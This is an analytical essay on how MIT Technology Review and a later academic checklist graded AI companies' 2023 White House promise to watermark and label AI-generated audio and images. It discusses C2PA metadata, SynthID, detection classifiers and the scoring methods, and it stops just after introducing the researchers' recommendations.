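# MIT Technology Review's July 2024 verdict on the White House AI watermarking promise

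## What the companies promised about marking AI content

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked seven AI companies what they had done about eight promises they made to the White House a year earlier. The fifth promise was to help people tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated. Heikkilä graded it "Good" but called watermarking experimental and still unreliable.

The promises date from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were not legally binding, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments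 left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies' actions or inform the public about them.

A voluntary promise has some merit here. It lets companies try different approaches, as Wang and colleagues grant, and the technology for marking AI content was unfinished in 2023. "There is technical work to be done," a White House official admitted in the AFP report that ran as SecurityWeek's *Tech Titans Promise Watermarks to Expose AI Creations*. But a company can make a public pledge and appear to act while changing nothing, and outsiders have trouble detecting this without monitoring.

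The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not specify whose regulations. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and talked of bipartisan legislation, which suggests American law. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

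### The four duties in commitment 5

The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Commitment 5 takes up one paragraph there, and that paragraph contains four duties that an outsider could try to check:

- (a) The companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms", including provenance systems, watermarking systems or both, for audio or visual content that their systems create. Provenance here means a record of where a file came from. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually one that people cannot perceive.
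- (b) They will develop tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software can use a service) to determine whether a particular piece of content came from their own system.
- (c) The mark or record should show which service or model made the content. It need not identify the user.
- (d) They pledge to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework that helps users distinguish human-made from AI-made audio and visual content.

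These duties differ a good deal in how much they demand. Under (a), a company may use only one of the two techniques, and "robust" is not defined. It is unclear whether a mark must survive only ordinary cropping and compression or also a determined attempt to remove it. Engineers treat those as separate problems, and the second is much harder. Duty (b) is more concrete, since a tool either exists or does not. But it covers only the company's own output, so a person with a suspicious picture of unknown origin might have to try the tools of all seven companies. The wording also leaves unclear whether the public can use the tools. Duty (d) requires only effort, so a company that attends a standards body's meetings has arguably met it, even if no common framework ever appears.

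None of the four has a deadline.

### What the wording leaves out

Commitment 5 covers only audio and visual content, which leaves out text, the main product of a chatbot. There were technical reasons to treat text differently. A paragraph copied from a chat window has no file to hold a record, and watermarks in short passages are hard to detect. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act, not the White House promise, as the reason for extending the company's work to text in the EU in October 2026.

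The commitments also exclude older and weaker systems. They apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" of July 2023. The White House text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 for images. It gives no example for audio, so it is hard to know what a new speech generator would have to surpass. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

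The duty to mark content also applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. Read literally, this rewards delay, because the longer a company takes to develop the watermark, the more products it can release without marking their content. The company would still have to develop the watermark, but without a deadline that is a weak constraint.

The last exemption covers audiovisual content that people can readily distinguish from reality, or that a company designs to be recognisable as the work of its AI system. The text's example is the default voices of AI assistants. An obvious cartoon would presumably be exempt too.

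Heikkilä graded the companies against a much shorter version of the promise. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet from the same day, the companies promise "robust" technology, for example watermarks, to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated". This version does not limit "content" to sound and pictures. Three cases show the difference.

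| Case | Full text | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| An essay from a chatbot | Outside | Inside |
| A photorealistic image | Inside, if the system is new and powerful enough | Inside |
| An assistant's standard voice | Outside | Inside |

Under the full text, small changes to a case can alter whether the promise applies. The same photorealistic image is not covered if it comes from an old model that the company still offers. A voice that the assistant has copied from a real person is covered, because it is not a default voice. The exemption for default voices makes sense for someone talking to the assistant, but less sense for someone who later hears a recording and does not recognise the voice.

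In July 2023, an official quoted by SecurityWeek already said that the promise "applies to audio and visual content", so this narrow reading was not a later excuse.

The fact sheet is also looser in a way that favours the companies. It omits duties (b), (c) and (d), with no mention of tools for checking content, identifiers or a common framework. A reader who relies on it can fault a company for not marking essays, which it never promised to do, and miss that the company lacks the tool it promised for checking images. On the other hand, the fact sheet's aim to "ensure that users know" is stronger than the full text's aim to "enable users to understand". A mark that a user could find with the right software might satisfy the full text, but it would hardly ensure that users know.

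### Signed provenance metadata

Whether a company can keep these promises depends on what the available techniques can do. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was edited. Photographs have long carried such records, but anyone can change an ordinary one. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA for short, therefore maintains an open standard for records with a cryptographic signature. Users see them under the name Content Credentials. For an image from an AI generator the process runs like this:

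1. The generator produces the image and writes a record with its origin, any edits, and a field that identifies the source as AI.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the image, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. It embeds the record in the image file, and the two travel together.
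5. The viewer's application recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.
6. If everything matches, the application shows a badge or icon.

A successful check proves who signed the record, that the record belongs to this file, and that nobody has altered either since the signature. It does not prove that the picture is true, because a photographer could stage a scene, sign the photograph and pass every step. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that the viewer has to decide how far to trust the signer.

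The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture's pixels. When someone takes a screenshot, the phone or computer creates a new file with roughly the same pixels and no record. OpenAI says metadata can also be lost when files are uploaded, downloaded, resized or converted to another format. Most people who remove a record this way don't realize it, so a missing record shows very little. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

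### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark can survive the screenshot because it is part of the picture. The best documented system is SynthID, the family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for images. It consists of two neural networks. An encoder $f$ takes a finished image $x$ and makes slight changes to its pixels. A matching detector $g$ takes any image and returns $+1$ if it finds the mark and $-1$ if it does not. The developers train both together to solve

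$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon .$$

$\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers and $\tau$ is a random everyday alteration, such as a crop or compression. The first term penalises the detector for missing the mark in an altered, marked image, and the second for reporting a mark where there is none. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked image below a small limit $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ would make the mark easier for the detector to find but also easier for people to see.

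After training, the developers choose the score above which the detector reports a mark. This fixes the false positive rate, the share of unmarked files that it reports as marked. The rate has to be tiny, because a detector that checks a billion unmarked images would produce ten million false alarms at a rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version Google offers to partners found 99.72% of marks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even under the worst of the everyday alterations in Google's tests. The next best method found 83.37%.

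The mark can also carry a payload, a hidden string of bits that distinguishes one model or customer from another, which is one way to meet duty (c). Because the encoder works on finished images from any model, Google can use one scheme for all its image generators.

Audio watermarks work similarly, with the signal placed in the waveform. Google marks a video's frames and audio track separately, so its checking tool can find a watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the frames.

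OpenAI, which now uses both SynthID and C2PA metadata for its images, runs a public page where people can upload a picture and check for either signal. The page puts duty (b) into practice. Barring rare errors, a match means that OpenAI's tools generated the image. OpenAI explains on its help page that a match does not mean the image is accurate, unedited or in the right context. A negative result proves even less. The metadata may be gone, the watermark may have degraded, or the picture may come from an unsupported product or from the time before OpenAI added the signals. The picture may also come from another company's tool, since a detector looks for one particular watermark.

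Logos in flat colours and black-and-white drawings are hard to mark because they have few places to hide a signal, and Google leaves some such images unmarked. People who want to conceal a file's origin can also remove its metadata or damage its watermark, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible.

Metadata holds more detail but a watermark lasts longer, so there is good reason to use both. Young and colleagues recommend linking them by having the watermark carry an ID, which a checking tool can use to recover the signed record from a database after the file has lost it. Commitment 5 does not require this. A company that attaches only metadata, which a screenshot removes, has still used one of the two techniques in duty (a). Whether it has kept its promise depends on what "robust" means, which the commitment does not define.

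### Classifiers

Both techniques need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, but a classifier doesn't, because it estimates whether AI made a file from the file's features and needs no mark.

The classifier that Ding, Wang and colleagues built in *AIGI-26* (2026) is a typical example. Fixed filters bring out fine texture, the relation of each pixel to its neighbours and the differences between colour channels. A separate branch analyses the image as a mixture of frequencies, where generators can leave statistical traces. A neural network combines these measurements into an estimated probability that the image is AI-generated, and anything above 0.5 counts as AI. The network learns to do this from thousands of labelled images.

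A classifier learns to detect the traces of the generators it was trained on. Ding and colleagues tested 15 existing classifiers on images from 26 recent generators and an equal number of real images. Most did about as well as chance. One of them, AIDE, correctly identified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones. After retraining on a sample from the same 26 generators, it reached 87.1% accuracy, and the researchers' own classifier reached 88.5%. So retraining works, but someone first has to collect images from each new generator.

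Results are worse on pictures that have circulated as evidence for some claim. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 such AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs for *WildAIGC-Bench*. One of the edits removed two parked vehicles from a photograph, to show that someone had cleared a fire hazard. Such a picture is hard to classify because almost all of it is still a real photograph. On average, ten specialised image classifiers caught about 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 12% of the photographs. If 100 of 1,000 pictures in a news feed were AI-made, a classifier with those rates would flag 28 of them and about 104 real photographs, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

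General-purpose AI models did better in the same test, catching 52% and wrongly flagging under 6%, partly because they can draw on knowledge of events. The model Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that wildfire. This is closer to fact-checking than to detecting traces in the pixels, and it will not help with a picture of an event nobody has reported.

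For commitment 5, a classifier is a poor substitute for a mark. Duties (b) and (c) concern which system made an image, and Gowal and colleagues stress that a classifier usually can't identify the system, even when it correctly detects that AI made the image. Classifiers are useful for images from generators whose makers never added a mark, including companies that made no promises to the White House.

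## How MIT Technology Review reached the grade Good

For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkilä (2024) relied mostly on what the companies told her. She asked all seven signatories for details of their work on the eight commitments. Six answered and Inflection declined to comment. Three outside experts also gave their views: Merve Hickok, who lectures at the University of Michigan, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, and Brandie Nonnecke, who directs the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California.

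Heikkilä published no scoring criteria. She gave each commitment one grade for the whole group, so the "Good" for commitment 5 covers companies with very different records, including one that didn't reply. This is normal for a news article, but a second person could read the same replies and reach another grade, with no published rule to settle the difference. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assesses a related pledge, an accord against deceptive election content that 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed in Munich in February 2024. It also works from the companies' own reports, but it publishes the rules behind its ratings.

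### The grade among the eight

"Good" was the middle of the three grades that Heikkilä used:

| Grade | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Very good | 7 (research on AI's risks to society), 8 (using AI on society's greatest challenges) |
| Good | 1 (security testing before release), 3 (protecting unreleased models from theft), 5 (marking AI content) |
| More work is needed | 2 (sharing information about risks), 4 (letting outsiders find and report flaws), 6 (public reporting of what models can and cannot do) |

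The lowest grades went to promises that require companies to open up to outsiders, and the highest went to work that companies could do themselves and would probably want to publicize. Commitment 5 involves both, because a company can build a watermark alone, but the watermark is of little use to the public until someone outside the company can check for it.

Hickok's overall judgement fits this pattern. In remarks that the University of Michigan School of Information published that week, she credited the companies with "some good practices towards their own products" but found them "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another one-year assessment, called adherence "patchy". Its headline sounds harsher than a "Good", but the article covers the commitments as a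 whole, and Heikkilä also found three of the eight lacking.

### The evidence for commitment 5

For commitment 5, Heikkilä mostly lists tools. Sorted by company, her evidence looks like this:

| Company | Evidence in the article |
|---|---|
| Amazon | An invisible watermark on images from its Titan Image Generator; C2PA membership |
| Anthropic | No watermarking tool, because its Claude model did not make images |
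| Google | SynthID, with text among its uses; C2PA membership |
| Inflection | None |
| Meta | Stable Signature, a watermark for images, and AudioSeal, a watermark for speech |
| Microsoft | C2PA membership; C2PA metadata on DALL-E 3 images |
| OpenAI | A watermark in Voice Engine, its custom voice model; a classifier for DALL-E 3 images; C2PA membership; C2PA metadata on DALL-E 3 images and Sora videos |

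The companies' own documents support most of this, but they also show that some of the tools had hardly reached the public.

Amazon's watermark holds up best. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available* (2024) that it previewed the generator at its 2023 re:Invent conference and that all the generator's images contain the mark. On 23 April 2024 it made a detection feature generally available in Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and suggested it to news organisations and fraud teams. Oddly, Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) still described the detection tool as a preview that July. Either way, Amazon had a watermark and a way to check for it, at least for one image generator that it sold mainly to businesses.

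Google's record was broader. Its vice president for government affairs, Isakowitz (2024), described it in a letter of 3 June to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked companies what they were doing about the Munich accord. SynthID marked images from Gemini, ImageFX and other consumer services, and Google had recently extended it to text in the Gemini app and video from the newly announced Veo model. In describing Google's marking and detection work, Isakowitz mentions a classifier for one audio model but no audio watermark. He also conceded "technical limitations" in labelling and detecting synthetic content, which matches Heikkilä's caution.

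The names of two watermarking methods do not establish which Meta products used them. Heikkilä's February 2024 newsletter column for MIT Technology Review, *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news*, gives a better clue. It reported that Meta had said that month it would add visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata to images people made with its AI tools, and label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

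Checking the details weakens OpenAI's list more than any other. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) confirms that the company began adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images early that year. But Voice Engine was in a "limited research preview", so its watermark protected very few listeners. Sora, the company's video model, was not yet on general release either. OpenAI promised in May to add the metadata when it launched Sora broadly, and Makanju (2024), its vice president of global affairs, also described this as a future step in a letter to Warner on 29 May. The article counts the Sora metadata as something the company had already done.

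OpenAI had a classifier for detecting DALL-E 3 images, but only testers it approved, such as research laboratories and journalism nonprofits, could use it. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of images not made by AI. It was worse at distinguishing DALL-E 3 images from those made by other AI models, wrongly flagging 5–10% of the latter. If a tester had 1,000 AI images, 100 of them from DALL-E 3, the classifier would flag about 98 of those 100 and 45 to 90 of the other 900, so about a third to a half of the flagged images would come from other models. This is a real weakness in a tool meant to identify images from one company's system.

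Heikkilä credits Microsoft with using metadata but not with a watermark of its own. That satisfies the full text of the promise, which lets a company choose either technique. Anthropic's excuse also holds under the full text, but it is weaker under the fact sheet's version, which does not exclude text. Claude produced a great deal of text, and Heikkilä credits Google in the same passage for marking text.

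### Who belonged to C2PA

Heikkilä counted Amazon among C2PA's members in July 2024 and Meta among the non-members. She was right about Meta and probably wrong about Amazon.

Microsoft had belonged to C2PA from the start. C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February 2024 that Google had joined, and OpenAI followed on 7 May. On 20 August, Parsons and Rosenthol told a web standards group that the coalition's steering committee had nine members (*Content Credentials & the C2PA*, 2024). C2PA also named nine when Meta joined on 5 September: Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Amazon joined on 12 September, according to C2PA, and on 20 September Amazon began attaching Content Credentials to Titan images (AWS, *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator*, 2024).

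The article could still be correct if Amazon was already a general member or contributor of C2PA in July, since neither sits on the steering committee. But C2PA wrote in September that Amazon had "joined the organization", which would be a strange way to describe a promotion to the committee. Amazon also named several AI safety partnerships in its July progress update, and C2PA was not among them.

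The slip matters a little for the grade, because Heikkilä gave the companies' commitment to the C2PA standard as one of her reasons. In July 2024, three of the seven signatories were on the steering committee. Membership is an imperfect measure of participation, since Meta was already using the standard to help it label other people's images. The number of signatories on the committee was also growing, and it reached five by mid-September.

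### The reasons for "Good"

In her brief explanation of the grade, Heikkilä calls watermarking experimental and still unreliable, but welcomes the research on it and the companies' commitment to C2PA. She concludes that this is "better than nothing", especially in a busy election year.

The companies had promised "robust" mechanisms, and she graded unreliable ones as good, I think because she was comparing them with what existed before. She was more open about this baseline in her February column for MIT Technology Review, where she called the companies' new measures "much better than the status quo, which is next to nothing". A default watermark on Titan images and signed metadata on DALL-E 3 images are clear progress from that starting point, but they only partly deliver what the companies promised, and their quality is uncertain. The grade therefore reflects effort and direction more than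 whether a person looking at a picture in July 2024 could find out where it came from.

Heikkilä mentions text in the passage only as one of the things SynthID could mark. She does not conclude there that text watermarking was weak or that the companies lacked a shared way to detect one another's marks. She was gloomier in her February column in MIT Technology Review, where she wrote that there were no reliable ways to label and detect AI-generated video, audio or text.

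The companies' own evidence on text watermarking was mixed. On 4 August 2024, two weeks after the article, OpenAI disclosed that it had developed a text watermark and was still deciding what to do with it. The method was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by running the text through a translation system or another model, or by asking for a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text. So at least one signatory had a text watermark that it chose not to release, which the full text of commitment 5 allowed.

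### Whether marking content addresses the harm

In Heikkilä's article, Bommasani questioned whether a technical fix such as watermarking makes real progress on the social concerns that lead people to want to know whether a machine made something.

Two of the scandals that Heikkilä mentioned in her February column in MIT Technology Review are good tests of this. In one, people spread deepfake pornography of the singer Taylor Swift. Much of the harm does not depend on deception. A viewer who knows the picture is fake can still enjoy it and pass it on, so an "AI-generated" label would do little to help the victim. Marks could help a platform find the pictures, but the platform would still have to remove them to reduce the harm.

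In the other case, robocalls used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden to tell voters to stay at home. The calls were meant to deceive, so a reliable watermark would in principle help. But people answering the phone have no detector, and the caller can choose a voice generator that adds no watermark. The US Federal Communications Commission responded by banning AI-generated voices in such calls, which does not require voters to do anything.

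The best defense of watermarks comes from Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI whom Heikkilä quoted in the same MIT Technology Review column. He wants to add friction at every stage of making and sharing a harmful deepfake, so that fewer people bother, even though determined people will still get through. That is a sensible standard, and marking can meet it where a platform reads the marks and acts on them, as C2PA says Meta did when it used Content Credentials to help label images in its apps. By this standard, watermarks are one obstacle among several. Heikkilä's own suggestions included having cloud providers and app stores ban services for making nonconsensual nude deepfakes, which would probably help the victims of those services more than any mark.

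The companies promised a technical mechanism and several of them built one, so Bommasani's doubt doesn't show that they broke their promise. But it is a reason not to read "Good" as a verdict on the problem of deepfakes.

### Whether the companies would have done it anyway

His other doubt was whether the promises had changed anything, since the companies might have taken the same steps without them. When the promises were announced in 2023, the newsletter article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines.

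Whether the work came before the White House promise differs by company, but Microsoft's clearly did. The PDF Association's *Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA)* lists Microsoft as a founder of the coalition, alongside Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic. It also lists Microsoft as a leader, with the BBC, of Project Origin, an earlier effort to trace the sources of news. C2PA published the first version of its standard in January 2022, a year and a half before the White House event.

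Google and Meta had also started working on watermarking before the promise. Google said at its developer conference in May 2023 that it would build watermarking into its generative models. It released SynthID for images about five weeks after the White House announcement, which is too soon for the promise to have prompted the research. Meta's researchers had posted their paper on Stable Signature in March 2023. The promise may still have affected how quickly the two companies put watermarks into products.

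Amazon provides the strongest evidence that the promise had an effect. When the company unveiled its Titan generator in November 2023, Vasi Philomin, its vice president for generative AI, told The Verge in an interview reposted by AIPressRoom that the watermark was part of the voluntary commitments. His statement isn't proof, since companies want the public to believe they keep their word, but he made it only about four months after the promise and about a specific feature of a new product. A year after the promise, Amazon again said the watermark helped carry out its commitments, but added that those commitments built on its existing approach.

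OpenAI falls somewhere in between. It dates its involvement in provenance standards from 2024, after the promise. But 2024 was also an election year and the year of the Munich accord, and OpenAI's and Google's letters to Senator Warner about that accord describe many of the same tools that Heikkilä counted towards the White House promise. It is therefore hard to tell which pledge, if either, led the companies to build those tools.

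Even so, joint promises may matter here, because a company that marks its content could lose customers. A business that buys AI-generated marketing material may not want readers or search engines to recognise it as AI-generated, so it could switch to a generator that doesn't mark its output. If the largest companies all agree to mark their content, each has less reason to fear losing customers to the others. They could still lose customers to competitors outside the agreement, and I know of no evidence that this reasoning decided the matter for any of the seven.

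How much this should affect the grade depends on what the grade is for. A company that promises to do what it had already planned, and then does it, has kept its promise. But if the grade is meant to show whether the White House can get results by asking for voluntary commitments, probably only Amazon's watermark deserves full credit, and the rest deserves somewhat less.

### The companies' own exam

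Nonnecke warned in the article that the companies were in effect writing the exam by which others would judge them. The warning fits commitment 5 because the administration drew up its terms in consultation with the companies, and a year later the companies supplied most of the evidence that they had met them. They had more reason to mention a watermark in a research preview than to say how few people it reached. Comments from outside experts help interpret the companies' replies, but they don't replace testing the tools.

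In her February column in MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä described herself as "pretty skeptical" of voluntary rules, because nothing holds companies to account and they can change the rules whenever they like. She was more hopeful about binding law such as the EU's AI Act. In another column in July 2024, she argued that voluntary promises can establish norms and let the public press companies to do better, even though a company can drop them as easily as it signed them.

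The timing of companies joining C2PA's steering committee gives her some support. Google joined in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon within a week of each other in September. No law required them to join, and commitment 5 asked only that they work with standards bodies "as appropriate". Companies may well find it awkward to stay out when they see their competitors join.

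## Scoring the same promise against a checklist

Shortly after the White House announcement, the open letter *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments* singled out commitment 5 as "concrete and actionable". Its author expected that outsiders could measure this promise, unlike most of the others.

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept the watermarking promise and the other seven commitments. They scored 16 companies: the seven original signatories, the eight that followed in September 2023, and Apple. One of the four researchers, Rishi Bommasani, had commented in Heikkilä's article, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Heikkilä. The two assessments are therefore not fully independent, though their methods were very different.

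### How the scoring worked

The researchers cut the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no such document. A company could therefore get a zero for something it had done. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside tests, partly so that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish. They searched by hand and also ran an automated query through Perplexity, an AI search service, for each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, then reviewed the pages it found. They stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024.

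Two of the researchers scored every pair independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The 75.6% overstates how consistent the scoring was, because yes-or-no scores often match by chance. Companies ended up with about 53% of all points, and two people who handed out points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

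Commitment 5 has four indicators: robust marking of audio, robust marking of visual content, tools for detecting the company's own output, and work with others on a technical framework. The duty to mark content therefore counts twice, and no indicator covers the duty to identify the service or model. A company could get a full score even if its watermark showed only that some AI system made the content.

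### Points for companies with nothing to mark

Companies scored highest on Commitment 5, averaging 92.2%, compared with 64% on the next best, public reporting. Fourteen of the 16 got 100%. Stability AI got 75%, because the researchers found no marking of its audio, and Apple got 0%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. It had said it intended to label AI images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

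Wang and colleagues warn that many companies passed only because they make no audio or visual models. They gave these companies the points automatically, as default passes. Counting the published entries one by one shows how much this matters:

| Companies | Possible points | Default passes | Points on evidence | Points refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven signatories of July 2023 | 28 | 9 | 19 | 0 |
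| Eight signatories of September 2023 | 32 | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Apple | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All 16 | 64 | 33 | 26 | 5 |

More than half of the 59 points companies received required no evidence. The seven companies that Heikkilä assessed have a perfect score, but nine of their 28 points are default passes. Anthropic and Inflection received four each, and one went to Amazon, whose Nova models did not produce audio.

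Eight of the 16 companies made audio or visual models. Six of them scored 100%, Stability AI scored 75% and Apple scored zero, for an average of 84.4%. The paper gives 83.9%, probably because it leaves out Amazon's audio point as not applicable, which makes the total 26 points out of 31. Both figures are higher than the average for any other commitment, so default passes do not explain the whole result.

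A company that makes no pictures cannot have broken a promise to mark them, so a zero would be unfair, but a pass suggests that it acted on the promise. The Brennan Center handled this better in its scorecard of the Munich election accord, marking duties outside a company's business "not applicable". It did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have policies on deceptive election content. Doing the same here would lower the headline figure from 92.2% to 83.9%.

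Default passes are hardest to defend for the indicator on standards work, because a company can help write a standard without having an image generator, and the full text requires this work of every company that makes the commitment. All eight companies without audio or visual models got the point by default.

The researchers also gave out default passes unevenly. They gave them to Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and several others because those companies' flagship models do not generate audio or images. But the flagships that the paper lists for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and o1, which produce text. For these three companies, the researchers also considered other products, such as DALL-E 3. That was sensible, but a company with a lesser-known image generator might have passed by default, while Meta had to show evidence.

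The automatic points affect the overall ranking too. Inflection satisfied 11 of the 30 indicators, or 37%. Without its four automatic points, it has 7 of 26, or 27%. Anthropic drops only from 80% to 77%, because it did well on most other commitments.

### How little could earn a point

Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave points for steps that met what they considered the "minimum viable standard for public accountability". That standard could be low, as some of the entries for commitment 5 show.

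Meta got the detection point for mentioning that it was building tools to identify markers that follow the C2PA standard and another from IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The tools weren't finished, and they read markers that any company can use, which makes them an odd fit for a promise about Meta's own output. In Meta's defence, the promise was only to "develop" tools and had no deadline. But the researchers refused Meta a point for detecting insider threats because it had only stated an intention, and an unfinished tool is no more usable by the public than an intended one.

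Google received its point for standards work because it contributed to the Synthetic Media Framework of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies. That framework sets out best practices, which are not obviously the "technical framework" in the promise. The generous scoring didn't change Google's result, because its seat on C2PA's steering committee, which the researchers count elsewhere in the paper, would have been much better evidence.

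Meta's point for audio is more doubtful. In the September signatories' version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the heading of commitment 5 includes the words "develop and deploy" mechanisms, and the researchers' own criterion is that a company "develops and implements" them. They cite Meta's introduction of AudioSeal as evidence but name no Meta product that used it.

Stability AI received two points for building Content Credentials into its API, because the researchers counted this both as marking pictures and as providing a tool for checking them. A signed record makes checking possible, but someone still has to provide the software that reads it.

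"Robust" appears in the names of the two marking indicators but not in the criteria for passing them. A visible label that anyone can crop out therefore earns the same point as an invisible watermark that survives cropping. The evidence for Meta's images is a visible label of this kind.

The scores are quite sensitive to such choices. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company gets the detection point only if the published evidence shows a tool that ordinary people could use by the end of 2024. Applied to three of the entries, the rule gives:

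| Company | Evidence | Published score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Unfinished tools for reading standard markers | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | Content Credentials Verify, which lets users inspect the metadata on DALL-E images from its cloud service | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | A classifier for DALL-E 3 images, which only approved testers could use | 1 | 0 |

With every other entry unchanged, the average over applicable points falls from 83.9% to 77.4%. Microsoft keeps its point even though its tool finds nothing after a screenshot removes the metadata. Microsoft would probably lose that point if the rule also required robustness.

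### Comparison with the magazine's grade

Heikkilä could learn unpublished information from the companies' replies. Wang and colleagues could also score companies that did not reply, such as Inflection, and anyone can look up the evidence for each point and dispute it, which is an advantage over a single grade for the whole group. But both assessments depend on what companies chose to disclose.

Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. On commitment 5 they do, since both found real work on watermarks and C2PA. Across all eight commitments the agreement is weaker than the paper suggests. Adding up the published points for the same seven companies gives this order:

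| Commitment | Heikkilä's grade | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (marking AI content) | Good | 100% |
| 6 (public reporting) | More work is needed | 76% |
| 2 (sharing information about risks) | More work is needed | 75% |
| 4 (letting outsiders report flaws) | More work is needed | 71% |
| 7 (research on AI's risks to society) | Very good | 71% |
| 1 (security testing before release) | Good | 57% |
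| 8 (society's greatest challenges) | Very good | 43% |
| 3 (protecting models from theft) | Good | 38% |

The three commitments that Heikkilä graded lowest all scored better here than three of the five she graded higher. This may be partly because the researchers included documents from the five months after her article, but the method probably matters more. The checklist is based on public documents, so companies score well for work they like to publish and lose points for security measures they have good reason to keep quiet. This also helps commitment 5, because a new watermark makes a good announcement.

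The checklist is no better than Heikkilä's grade at measuring the effect on people who see the pictures. A company would get the point for a tool like Google's SynthID whether the detector found 99% of marks or 9%, and whether the company used it on all its products or only one. Heikkilä at least called the technology unreliable, which a yes-or-no score can't show.

### Other scorecards

Transformer's July 2024 review does not discuss watermarking. Its most relevant evidence comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He gave the example of bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that satisfied the commitment's wording but excluded important safety problems, such as ways to get around a model's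 safeguards. Meta's unfinished detection tools are a similar case.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025) asked Amazon for a statement on its progress under both the White House commitments and the Munich accord. The scorecard it published the following February rates companies only on the accord, but it is a useful comparison because it allows for partial success. Stability AI had cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition founded by Adobe, as evidence of cooperation across the industry. The Brennan Center complained that the company cited no concrete contributions, and said that such general statements led to many of its "partially met" ratings. Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI a full point for standards work, citing its collaboration with the same coalition and its work on adopting C2PA metadata. The two assessments cover different pledges, and they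 also apply different standards of proof.

More recent scorecards cover AI safety in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes one from the Future of Life Institute, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. These reviewers too relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and only five of the companies completed the institute's survey.

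### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, and each would fix a problem with this one.

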